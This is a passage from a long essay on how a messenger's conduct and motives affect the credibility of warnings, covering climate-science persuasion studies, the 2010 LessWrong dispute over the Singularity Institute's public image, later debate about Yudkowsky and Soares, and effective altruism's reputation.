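| Neighbour | Strict | 0.56 | 2.95 |

Compared with a moderate lifestyle, a wasteful one lowered interest by 0.51 points for the scientist but only 0.18 for the neighbour. People apparently hold experts to a higher standard. The scientist was no more persuasive overall than the neighbour, whom participants found slightly more credible on average.

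The evidence that strictness backfires is much weaker. Interest was about 0.1 points lower for the strict Branner than for the moderate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sparkman and Attari suggest a possible reason is do-gooder derogation, the tendency to disparage people whose moral conduct seems to reflect badly on one's own. They found no extra benefit from strictness, so a climate scientist who wants to persuade people has little to gain from a strict lifestyle over a moderate one.

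### Buying green to be admired

A critic can also say that an advocate lives modestly to win admiration. *Going Green to Be Seen* (Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh, 2010) provides the best-known evidence that status drives green behaviour. Some students read a story about starting work at a prestigious company, meant to make them want status, while others read a neutral story or none. The students then chose between a luxurious product and a greener one at the same price. Among 168 students, 54.5% of those who had read the status story chose the greener car, against 37.2% of the rest.

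In a second experiment, 93 students imagined shopping either in a store or alone at home on a computer. The status story made green products more attractive in the store but, if anything, less attractive at home. In a third experiment, with 156 students, the story made green products more attractive when they cost more than the ordinary versions, but not when they cost less. Someone who only wanted to help the environment would have no reason to prefer buying in public or paying more, so this pattern helps distinguish status from environmental concern as a motive.

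However, the samples were small and several of the results only just reached statistical significance. *Collaborative registered replication of Griskevicius et al. (2010)* (Lazarevic, Wagge and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first experiment with 3,774 people in six countries and found that the story had no detectable effect on their choices. The one site that checked whether the story made people want status found a far weaker effect than the original team had reported. The theory may be wrong, or the story may have failed to make people want status enough to affect their choices. The replication did not repeat the comparisons of public with private shopping or of high with low prices.

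*The Paradox of 'Green to be Seen'* offers some support from real shops. Customers of a high-status sustainable grocery chain used its branded bags more than customers of a lower-status chain used theirs, and were more likely to buy new bags instead of bringing their own. But the two groups of customers may differ in more than their desire for status. Accusing a climate campaigner of showing off relies on a plausible idea with thin evidence, and none of these experiments involved anyone giving a warning.

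### Do climate scientists exaggerate?

Sceptics have often accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win attention and research money. They like to quote Stephen Schneider, who had argued that nuclear war would cause a milder "nuclear autumn", as saying that scientists must offer scary scenarios and make little mention of their doubts. They leave out that Schneider was describing a conflict between telling the whole truth and getting media coverage. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

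Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists are more likely to understate a danger than to exaggerate it, a tendency the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama". Science values restraint, so scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They may also play down a danger because they fear the kind of attack that Schneider suffered. They would then be protecting their reputations, like the volunteers who preferred to warn anonymously.

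Brysse and colleagues compared forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with what happened. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer ice in the Arctic also shrank much faster than the models had predicted. Temperatures rose about as fast as forecast, or somewhat faster.

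The record is less one-sided than this suggests. The panel's first report, in 1990, predicted too much warming and too fast a rise in sea level. Brysse and colleagues also treat a 2009 review as independent support for a 2007 study led by Stefan Rahmstorf, although the two used much of the same data and Rahmstorf helped write both. Some individual scientists were far too dramatic. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, predicted that the Arctic's summer sea ice could be gone within four years, but there was still summer ice in 2016.

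The blog RealClimate (2019) also questioned the explanation, arguing that the examples show scientists prefer effects they can calculate to effects they can only describe. For example, frozen ground in the far north holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, but the panel's projections at the time left out the effects of its thawing. Scientists may have omitted these effects because they were alarming or because they couldn't yet put a number on them. One test would be whether scientists also leave out effects that are hard to calculate but would *reduce* the warming. If they do, the problem is a preference for numbers rather than a fear of drama.

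RealClimate also points out that anyone with an exciting theory of doom can use the idea to dismiss every scientist who disagrees. Sceptics can use the charge of alarmism in the same way against every scientist who is worried. A listener can't judge from either charge whether a particular forecast is sound.

The idea has also been stated more strongly than the evidence supports. Science Feedback asked specialists to review a *New York Times* article that said scientists had badly underestimated climate change, and published the review as *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. One of the specialists, Alexis Berg of Harvard, replied that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

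### Scientists who campaign

Many scientists fear that they will lose the public's trust if they campaign for a policy. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in a 2014 experiment, published in 2017. They showed American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, ranging from a plain report of evidence to a demand for a particular policy (The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*). The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives the sample as 1,235 people.

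Only one of the six posts harmed Wilson's credibility, the one in which he called for more nuclear power stations. He lost no credibility by calling for limits on emissions from coal plants, so people seem to have objected to nuclear power more than to campaigning. Attari and colleagues likewise found that their researcher lost a little credibility when recommending nuclear power or a stable population.

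The experiment had about 200 people for each post, so it could have missed a small loss of trust. Each participant also saw only one post, whereas a real campaigner may become known mainly for campaigning. The climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned colleagues not to treat the study as permission to say anything they liked.

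People are also more supportive of advocacy in general than of advocacy for a particular policy. In a 2021 survey, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. According to Scientific American, support fell to 62% and 51% when the policy was a carbon tax.

A Dutch experiment found that advocacy can even increase a scientist's credibility (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*). In it, 996 people read an article by an invented professor on why gardens should have plants instead of paving. Some read a neutral version, and others read a version in which he told them to remove their tiles. Readers of the second version found him more credible, especially in how much he cared about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action.

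But in the second version the professor also admitted that the effects were hard to calculate, and said that he had recently removed the tiles from his own garden. The admission may have made him seem honest, and removing the tiles was a small credibility-enhancing display. Either could have raised his credibility without the advocacy. Van Sebille and colleagues also deliberately chose a mild subject in Dutch gardens, and a call to close coal mines might have been received differently.

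### Frightening messages

A warning can spread widely without getting people to act. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large international team published a test of eleven ways to encourage climate action, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One of them, a "doom and gloom" message about the terrible consequences of warming, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach.

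The team also offered participants the tedious job of picking out certain numbers from screens full of them, and had a real tree planted for each page they finished. None of the eleven approaches made people work harder, and the doom message made them do less. Fear may have made planting a few trees seem pointless to some people. Others may just have been tired after reading a long and upsetting text.

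Sharing a post takes seconds and shows others that the sharer cares, while nobody saw who had planted trees. A speaker who mainly wants an audience therefore has a reason to frighten people even if fear makes them less helpful, but sincere speakers can sound just as frightening.

### Whose side the messenger is on

People often judge a climate policy by which politicians support it. In experiments published in 2018, the psychologists Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman described the same policies to Democrats and Republicans but varied which party had proposed them. Both groups preferred policies from their own party, and both expected other people to be more partisan than they were.

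The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage to find the origins of the partisan split. Early on, journalists quoted far more Democratic politicians than Republican ones on climate change, and Republican voters' doubts tended to grow after Democrats had spoken. If Merkley and Stecula are right, many Republicans became sceptical because Democrats were giving the warning, not because their own leaders doubted it. Gore may therefore have made Democrats care more about warming and Republicans care less, even though his film presented the same message to both.

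Scientists also lose credibility when they show their own politics. When 3,700 Americans rated invented academics with different political posts on social media, they found the neutral ones most credible. Credibility fell steadily as the posts became more partisan in either direction, and readers on the opposite side reacted worst. Wilson's Facebook posts about climate policy damaged credibility much less, which suggests people accept a scientist's policy views more readily than signs of party loyalty.

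People also underestimate how many others support climate action. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber reported that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that Americans on average guessed 37% to 43%. Peter Andre and colleagues found a similar error in a survey of 125 countries, published in 2024. In that survey, 69% of respondents said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but respondents thought only 43% of their compatriots would. Saying this in a survey is easier than paying, so the share who would actually give is probably lower than 69%. People who wrongly think they are in a minority may keep quiet, which makes support look even lower.

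Trust in scientists has held up better than one might expect from these divisions. A survey of 68 countries, published in 2025, found that majorities in almost all of them wanted scientists to take part in policymaking. Analysing the same survey, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues found that people trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general, and that the gap was wider on the political right. Divisions within some countries, such as the United States, are much sharper than the international average.

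### Disruptive protest

Some activists block roads or throw soup at paintings, and more moderate campaigners worry that this discredits the whole movement. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme tactics usually reduce support for the activists who use them, because observers identify less with those activists. But these tactics can increase support for other groups with the same aims. In two experiments with a total of 2,772 people, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described a movement with a moderate group and a radical one. Participants supported the moderate group more when the radical group used more extreme tactics, apparently because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. Making the radical group's demands more extreme did not have this effect.

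There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and afterwards, and found that support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose most among those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and everyone in Britain could have heard about the protest, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The survey also covered only one country and a short period, so it would have missed any later rise in opposition to climate policy.

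### Climate change and AI

The findings about conduct probably apply in part to AI, where the closest match for a climate scientist who flies is someone who warns about AI while helping to build it. That person may reason that other developers would continue without them, just as the flight would leave without the scientist. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because a leading company can greatly affect which systems exist and how soon, whereas one passenger has almost no effect on the climate. The company's staff also earn far more from their work than a scientist gains from a conference. Building AI is therefore a stronger reason than flying to question a warner's commitment, although someone who thinks they can make AI safer could sincerely warn about it while building it.

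Listeners have much better ways to check a warning about the climate than one about AI. Thermometers recorded the warming that Hansen predicted, and the IPCC has published forecasts since 1990 that outsiders can compare with the results. AI researchers measure how quickly systems are improving, but a more capable system is not necessarily more dangerous, and no instrument records how close anyone is to losing control of it. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports, but its first full edition came out only in January 2025, so it has no long record of forecasts to judge.

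Oil and AI companies have also behaved differently. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s. The company nevertheless spent years telling the public that the science was too uncertain. A listener who knew that oil companies profited from doubt had good reason to discount their reassurances. In AI, the heads of several leading companies have warned that their technology could cause human extinction. If they expect such warnings to bring stricter rules and lower profits, they are speaking against their interests and their warnings deserve more trust. If they expect the warnings to make their products look powerful, or to bring in rules that only large companies can afford to follow, the warnings deserve less.

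## The 2010 dispute over the Singularity Institute's public image

People who warn about AI were arguing about their own credibility long before many people listened to them. In August 2010 a mathematics graduate student writing as multifoliaterose posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* on the forum LessWrong. The student criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian charity that wanted any superhuman AI to be "Friendly", meaning safe for humanity. Most of the criticism concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, whose essays had attracted many of LessWrong's readers.

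### How a warning could increase the danger

The student agreed that existential risk deserved more attention, but thought that some of the people asking for it were doing harm. When people hear a claim they can't believe, they think less of the speaker, and some of that dislike spreads to the speaker's cause. If the cause is preventing extinction, they become less willing to think about extinction. People who have never heard the speaker may also avoid the subject, so that nobody associates them with cranks. If enough people react this way, fewer will work on preventing a catastrophe, and the risk will rise. The student pointed out that this could happen even if everything the speaker said was true.

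On this account, listeners react worst when the speaker seems to be after status. The student's main example was a video in which Yudkowsky discussed what would happen if a meteorite hit him. He said that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for getting the planet through to safety, and a colleague would look out for "another Eliezer Yudkowsky". He added that he didn't currently know of anyone else who could do that.

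Many listeners would take this as a claim to be one of the most important people alive, and would have no way to check it. The student argued that people who wrongly believe such a thing about themselves vastly outnumber those who are right, so a stranger should assume the claim is false. Yudkowsky complained that readers were confusing what he had said with what someone might take him to mean. The student's reasoning is sound, but it gives no reason to doubt that AI is dangerous, and the student feared that listeners would reject both claims together.

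The post concluded that giving money to the institute probably increased existential risk, and that donors should withhold it until the staff became more careful. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow there, thought the institute had done the cause some harm but more good.

Both sides argued from anecdotes. The student knew many clever people who had heard of Yudkowsky and did not find him credible. A commenter called komponisto, by contrast, had become interested in AI risk only because Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning were so impressive. Both samples were biased, since the student mostly knew mathematicians, and people whom Yudkowsky had put off were unlikely to be reading LessWrong. Another commenter, XiXiDu, posted hostile remarks about Yudkowsky from people who worked on reducing existential risks. Someone replied that a collection of complaints about a person shows only that many people have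 heard of them.

### A few strong allies

Yudkowsky answered that he would rather have a few really good allies than many mediocre ones who thought the idea was cool and did nothing about it. He cared mainly about the top 5% of his audience, but also about how fast his ideas spread, because that affected how many people were in that 5%. He expected to have little effect on Congress.

Some invented figures show what this reply depends on. Suppose a blunt speaker addresses 1,000 people and wins over 20, who each give the cause 100 hours. A more careful speaker addresses the same number and wins over 200, who each give 5 hours. The blunt speaker raises 2,000 hours and the careful one 1,000. But suppose the blunt speaker also puts off 300 people who would otherwise have each given 5 hours to some other organisation with the same aims. The cause then loses 1,500 hours, which reduces the blunt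 speaker's net contribution to 500.

Yudkowsky's reply therefore works if the other listeners ignore him, but may fail if he turns them against the cause. One commenter under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* argued that, for fundraising, a person who thinks you are mad is no worse than one who has never heard of you. That may be true of the institute's own income, but it leaves out what that person might have given to another organisation. Several commenters recommended the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford instead, which Nick Bostrom directed and which had a more respectable academic image.

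Other commenters doubted that a few strong allies would be enough. One pointed out that in a democracy the other 95% choose the government. Another said it mattered what funding agencies, technology companies, military planners and students choosing a career thought about AI. The student guessed only the least conformist 1% of people were then willing to take existential risk seriously, and that better public relations might raise that to 5%.

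### Bluntness, evasion and evidence

One commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying the student had overlooked how much respect people lose by being evasive. The commenter used to watch Yudkowsky's online debates in dread, expecting him to dodge any question whose honest answer would sound mad. Yudkowsky answered directly each time and, in the commenter's opinion, sounded reasonable. The commenter argued that people despise politicians and lawyers for saying what they don't believe, and would be even less forgiving of a small group that nobody thought they needed. Yudkowsky was glad that someone had noticed. Another reader objected that people say they hate politicians but vote for them anyway.

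A commenter called SarahC thought the institute had a more serious problem than its manners. It was worried about a technology that did not yet exist, and she knew of no reliable way to predict which technologies people would develop. She also thought anyone worried about AI should be in close touch with the university researchers who were building it. In her view, people who study epidemics had better public relations "by necessity", because they have to get their work past reviewers and funders and so have already answered a good deal of criticism by the time the public hears from them.

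Supporters replied that the institute's case didn't rest on one detailed forecast. Something much cleverer than people could do harm with any of several technologies, such as engineered viruses or attacks on computer systems, and only one of them had to work. That makes the conclusion less fragile, but it still requires someone to build a machine that clever, which was the step SarahC doubted. Her criticism also suggested that seeking independent review would be more useful to the institute than watching its tone, since a more modest speaker will not help much if listeners distrust a warning because no outsider has examined it.

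### Warning as a way to look good

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, wondered why anyone cared about existential risk. He argued that evolution should have made people concentrate on having children and leave the survival of the species to others. Most people did seem to ignore the subject. Commenters cited a magazine article, and Tyler quoted its comparison of academic publications. A search for beetles found 245,000 results, while one for "human extinction" found fewer than 1,200.

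Tyler thought that signalling best explained the exceptions, since someone who worries about everyone in the world appears to care a great deal. The end of the world also alarms people more than any ordinary threat, so they hurry to warn their friends, who are grateful and pass the warning on. In related comments, he added that prophecies of doom are ancient, which suggested to him that they owe more to human psychology than to events.

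Some readers thought it bad form to call people insincere without evidence. One answered that Tyler had offered no way to distinguish a worthwhile attempt to save the world from one that merely served its supporters' status, since both would look the same. Rejecting the danger because of the warners' motives would be an example of the genetic fallacy. Tyler said that he was not doing this, and only wanted to find out how much of the belief these motives explained and how much was left over. Another commenter said that concern can be genuine even if a desire for status helped cause it. One reader admitted to enjoying feeling like an important member of the tribe.

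Tyler's theory also fits poorly with the facts that he and others reported. If warning of extinction were a good way to win admiration, more people should have been doing it. In 2010, people who did it seem to have lost respect outside the community. The student had regularly heard people ridicule Yudkowsky, and a commenter who loved his writing felt an urge to distance themselves from him when talking to anyone they wanted to impress. Warning about AI may still have earned people status on LessWrong.

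Tyler's best point was that the people most likely to found an organisation against some danger are those with the most extreme views of it, and that they attract others who agree. The organisation's estimate of the danger will then tend to be too high, even if all its members are honest. This is a reason to give more weight to outsiders who have studied the same arguments.

### Scoring LessWrong as a cult

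Under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, commenters also disagreed about whether the LessWrong community was a cult. One said that it matched none of the seven cult checklists collected on Wikipedia. Another applied two of them, by Eileen Barker and Shirley Harrison, and concluded from both that LessWrong was probably a cult. This commenter said that members took many of their opinions from Yudkowsky, divided people into "us" and "them", and told critics to go away and read his very long series of essays. A third applied the same two lists and concluded that LessWrong was probably not a cult, finding that two to four of Barker's six signs applied, only one of them strongly, and that two to six of Harrison's applied, all weakly.

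They mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about what the facts showed. Some members had arranged to have their bodies frozen after death, in the hope that future doctors would revive them, and the second commenter took this as evidence that they let Yudkowsky make major decisions for them. The third replied that most members had not done so, and that posts criticising the practice received plenty of votes. This commenter also offered to give $50 to charity if the institute turned out to pay Yudkowsky far more than similar charities paid their researchers. Someone looked up his 2008 salary, which was $88,610, and compared it with a median local income of $69,000. This didn't settle the bet, which depended on what researchers at similar charities earned.

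The leader of a professional team for the card game *Magic: The Gathering* then scored the team on the same lists and found that it met nearly every criterion. The team kept apart from outsiders before tournaments, regarded some rivals as enemies, followed its leader's decisions, and had members whose devotion to the game had alienated their families. A checklist helps to identify cults only if ordinary groups score much lower than cults do, and a determined scorer could apparently use these two to make almost any group look like a cult. The team leader said, however, that the other lists would be harder to fudge.

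Yudkowsky's recent deletion of a post by a member called Roko was more damaging than any checklist. The post was about a future AI that might torture people who had failed to help create it. The idea had frightened some readers, and Yudkowsky also banned discussion of it. One newcomer said that a stranger who read about the episode would be irrational *not* to suspect a cult, unless they had also seen a lot of the site's best work. But the long, open argument over the student's post was evidence that members could criticise their leaders.

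### The critic's second thoughts

By October the student regretted much of the campaign and listed eight mistakes in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. The first was to start during the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to reply. Some supporters took the timing for a deliberate ambush. The student had also criticised the institute without praising anything it did well, and had not shown the posts to a supporter beforehand. Long conversations with Shulman later revealed what the student called "crucial misconceptions" about the institute's work.

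Another mistake was to state an extreme opinion before giving the reasons for it. After accusing Yudkowsky of overconfidence, the student had told him that his chance of playing a critical part in a successful Friendly AI project was less than one in a billion. A commenter whose own rough estimate was at least one in 10,000 showed how hard it is to justify such a low number. Suppose you are 90% sure that the student's reasoning is right and give a 10% chance to the commenter's. Your overall estimate should then be:

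0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/100,000

That is 10,000 times the student's figure, even though you think the student is probably right. Yudkowsky objected more broadly that the student's argument seemed to forbid anyone from ever believing they were saving the world. He wanted people to judge the factual premises on their own merits, whatever the conclusion implied about him.

The student still held the original concern. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, had said that appearing less confident than you are is equivalent to lying. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the student replied that a speaker can honestly sound less certain by giving the evidence before the conclusion. But in February 2014 the student added a note to the original post, writing that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed, because the post had relied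 on an unrepresentative picture of the institute. The student also wrote that the institute had since changed a great deal and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that the criticisms no longer applied.

### Yudkowsky's record

The critics in 2010 worried that outsiders would not believe Yudkowsky enough, but by 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, was worried that people inside the movement believed him too much. Yudkowsky had published a post, "Death with Dignity", that treated humanity's destruction by AI as virtually certain. It contained few new arguments but had a large effect on readers, which Garfinkel took as a sign that many of them were relying on Yudkowsky's word.

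Garfinkel therefore looked at Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. He thought Yudkowsky had held some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology at each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Some readers said it was unfair to bring up what amounted to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers form such a belief and then devote years of their working lives to it, and that the old prediction closely resembled the new one. He concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

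Garfinkel had chosen the examples himself and openly called them cherry-picked, which makes them weak evidence of how often Yudkowsky was wrong. He later said that his overall conclusion had needed more support. One critic argued that anyone who explores a new subject will have a mixed record, while people who never make bold claims avoid embarrassing mistakes. This critic thought readers should rely on Yudkowsky for which ideas to take seriously, and much less for exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought that the movement had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. Having thought of the danger first does little to qualify someone to estimate that chance, and might even count against them, since a person can be early because they are too easily convinced.

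### Speaking without embarrassment

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave nearly the opposite of the student's advice in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). He thinks listeners will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the people who hold it seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if those people describe it as obvious and serious. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied that he was more worried about a superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

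Soares's main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But Soares also reported that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities they wrote to answered. The praise shows that a blunt message did not put off everyone with a reputation to protect, but not that bluntness worked better than caution, because nobody sent out a milder version of the book for comparison.

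Soares and a friend had already disagreed over similar evidence. The friend had helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that, by Soares's description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had wanted the bill to name the threat of extinction and include stronger rules. After the governor vetoed it, the friend thought that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation, and that someone who expects everyone to die looks suspicious when asking for annual reports. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both views. The endorsements made the friend reconsider, but a message that worked in 2025 might still have failed two years earlier.

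Soares conceded in a footnote to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can provoke a backlash. He was defending plain statements of the danger, while the student had objected mostly to statements about Yudkowsky's own importance, so a speaker could follow the advice of both. Soares could also tell doubters that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies shared his concern, which nobody could have said in 2010. One reader warned that people dislike having a disputed claim presented as obvious, because it suggests that the speaker thinks they are stupid. Another agreed with Soares about confidence but not about doom, and advised speakers to work out what they really believed and say it without embarrassment.

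### What became of the 2010 predictions

The student's central claim, that Yudkowsky's remarks increased existential risk, still can't be tested, because nobody knows how people would have reacted to a more modest Yudkowsky. Fears that he would discredit the subject now look exaggerated, because many leading AI scientists have come to share the concern about AI. But they had other reasons, above all the rapid progress of AI, and might have come to share it sooner if the institute had made a better impression. MIRI has tried to persuade Congress despite Yudkowsky's low expectations of it. In 2025 Soares was meeting politicians in Washington, and complained that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public.

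Some of the smaller predictions in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* are easier to check. One commenter admitted that too few people understood the problem of making AI safe, but correctly expected this to be "visibly less of a problem in another 10 years". By 2020 several universities had AI safety research groups, as did the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Another commenter wrongly thought that people would find Roko's deleted post too obscure to write about. Journalists have retold the story many times as "Roko's basilisk".

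A critic called JRMayne predicted that AI would advance step by step, through a large group of clever people at Google or somewhere similar. The institute's supporters gave more weight to the possibility that a small team would have a sudden insight. So far, JRMayne has been right about who would build advanced AI and mostly right that progress would be gradual, although people still disagree about whether a sudden leap could come later.

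The sceptics did worse on timing. Komponisto expected general AI to take "a century or two", because engineers would have to assemble thousands or even millions of specialised programs. Another commenter cited mathematical results showing how little some neural networks could recognise. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, and a single one can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. A third sceptic could imagine a machine that understood an English sentence, but found it hard to believe in one that could control the Earth's destiny. Someone replied that the second was only modestly harder than the first. Machines now understand English very well, and people still disagree about how much harder the second step is.

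Yudkowsky also compared Friendly AI with P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science that asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. He said he wouldn't be too surprised if proving that they can't was harder for the unaided human mind than building a Friendly AI. He then asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to come first; as of 2026, neither has been achieved.

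## Effective altruism and the collapse of FTX

In 2010 the Singularity Institute's critics worried that its manner would drive donors away. Within a few years, people who feared AI had found much richer supporters in effective altruism, a movement then best known for giving money to the world's poor. Psychologists have found that people often mistrust conspicuous do-gooders, so the movement's reputation for generosity may not have made warnings about AI easier to believe. In November 2022 the collapse of FTX, the company run by the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave people a much better reason for mistrust.

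### From malaria nets to AI

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the original idea as treating charity like a maths problem, in which donors work out what saves the most lives per dollar. Bed nets that protect children from malaria did well on this test.

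Supporters then applied similar arithmetic to extinction. If a malaria charity saves one life for every $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. If $1 billion of research lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, and far more if future generations count. The one-in-10,000 figure is the weak point, because nobody can measure how much a research grant changed the chance of extinction, whereas a malaria charity can count nets and deaths.

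Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder to accept this reasoning, and it made AI risk a priority in the mid-2010s. It mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of the movement's supporters took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Resentment of do-gooders

A person who gives away a tenth of their income may make others uncomfortable by making them feel that they should too. Minson and Monin (2011) studied this kind of discomfort in *Do-Gooder Derogation* by asking 47 meat-eating students to write three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half wrote at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying".

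The students also rated how moral vegetarians and meat-eaters were, from −3 to +3. They put vegetarians only 0.32 points higher, but expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89. Those who expected the biggest gap tended to write the most negative words.

In a second study, 255 meat-eating students rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. Half of them first considered what vegetarians would think of their morals. This group rated vegetarians only 0.17 points lower on a seven-point scale, and both groups' ratings were still slightly better than neutral. Oddly, the students who had imagined being judged were, if anything, a little less keen on eating meat afterwards. Minson and Monin suggest that disparaging vegetarians had already relieved these students' discomfort, so they had less need to defend meat. People may therefore disparage a messenger without becoming more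 hostile to the message.

Most listeners have no part in building AI, so a warning about it doesn't imply that they are doing wrong. If do-gooder derogation affects responses to these warnings at all, it should be strongest among AI developers and among people who have just heard that they ought to donate.

### Good deeds that pay

People can also turn against a good deed because the doer gained from it. Dan Pallotta's for-profit company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years, and he earned nearly $400,000 a year. When the public found out, the criticism helped destroy the company. By his account, donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

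Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, tested this reaction with stories. In one, a man spent several hours a week volunteering where a woman worked because he wanted to win her affection. Some readers read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. They rated his morality on a nine-point scale, giving him an average of 4.75 for helping at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop, although his motive was the same. A third group read both stories and rated the two men about equally.

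In another experiment, 93 people imagined choosing between a fundraiser who took 5% of whatever he raised and one who charged a flat $10,000 but usually raised less. Those who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 to avoid hiring the man who took a percentage, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a corporation.

Newman and Cain think that a self-interested good deed makes people imagine a selfless version and judge the doer against it, whereas plain selfishness doesn't prompt that comparison. In support of this, readers preferred a businessman who gave to charity for publicity over one who bought advertising once they were reminded what each could have done instead. People also thought better of the clothing company Gap when they considered that it need not have donated anything, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable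 Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*. Several of the differences between groups were only just statistically significant, but the explanation is useful for judging a well-paid AI safety researcher. Listeners may compare that person with an unpaid volunteer, when the realistic alternative was a better-paid job making AI more powerful.

### Why hypocrisy is worse

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale asked why people dislike a hypocrite more than someone who does the same wrong openly. They propose that condemning bad behaviour, such as cheating, signals that a person doesn't do it, so hypocrites gain a good reputation they don't deserve.

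In the first study, 619 people read stories about misconduct, such as an athlete taking drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if they knew nothing about how the character behaved. In later studies, condemning a wrong improved a person's image more than simply denying having done it, and people judged a hypocrite more harshly than a liar. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* reports that participants thought characters who condemned something but admitted sometimes doing it themselves were no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Confessing to an unrelated fault didn't help.

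On this account, listeners object mainly to the false impression, which may help explain why people gave a lower rating to the climate researcher with the large house.

### Giving by calculation

Effective altruists choose whom to help in an unusual way, and this also affects what others think of them. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who weighed up a charity's cost-effectiveness seemed less moral, and less attractive as friends or partners, than people who gave out of empathy. Participants knew this, and when the researchers drew attention to reputation, they became more likely to choose a moving cause over a cost-effective one. Someone who only wanted the general public's admiration would therefore do better to give out of empathy, though weighing cost-effectiveness may well earn status inside the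 movement. One of the researchers, David Moss, also surveys opinion of effective altruism for Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement.

The penalty depends on what people want from the giver. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, told some participants about Susan, a grandmother who had won $2,000. She could pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Others read about a woman choosing between cheering up her lonely mother and rebuilding houses for flood victims. Across both stories, 192 people gave these average ratings out of 7:

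| Rating | Helped her relative | Helped strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Would make a good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Would make a good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

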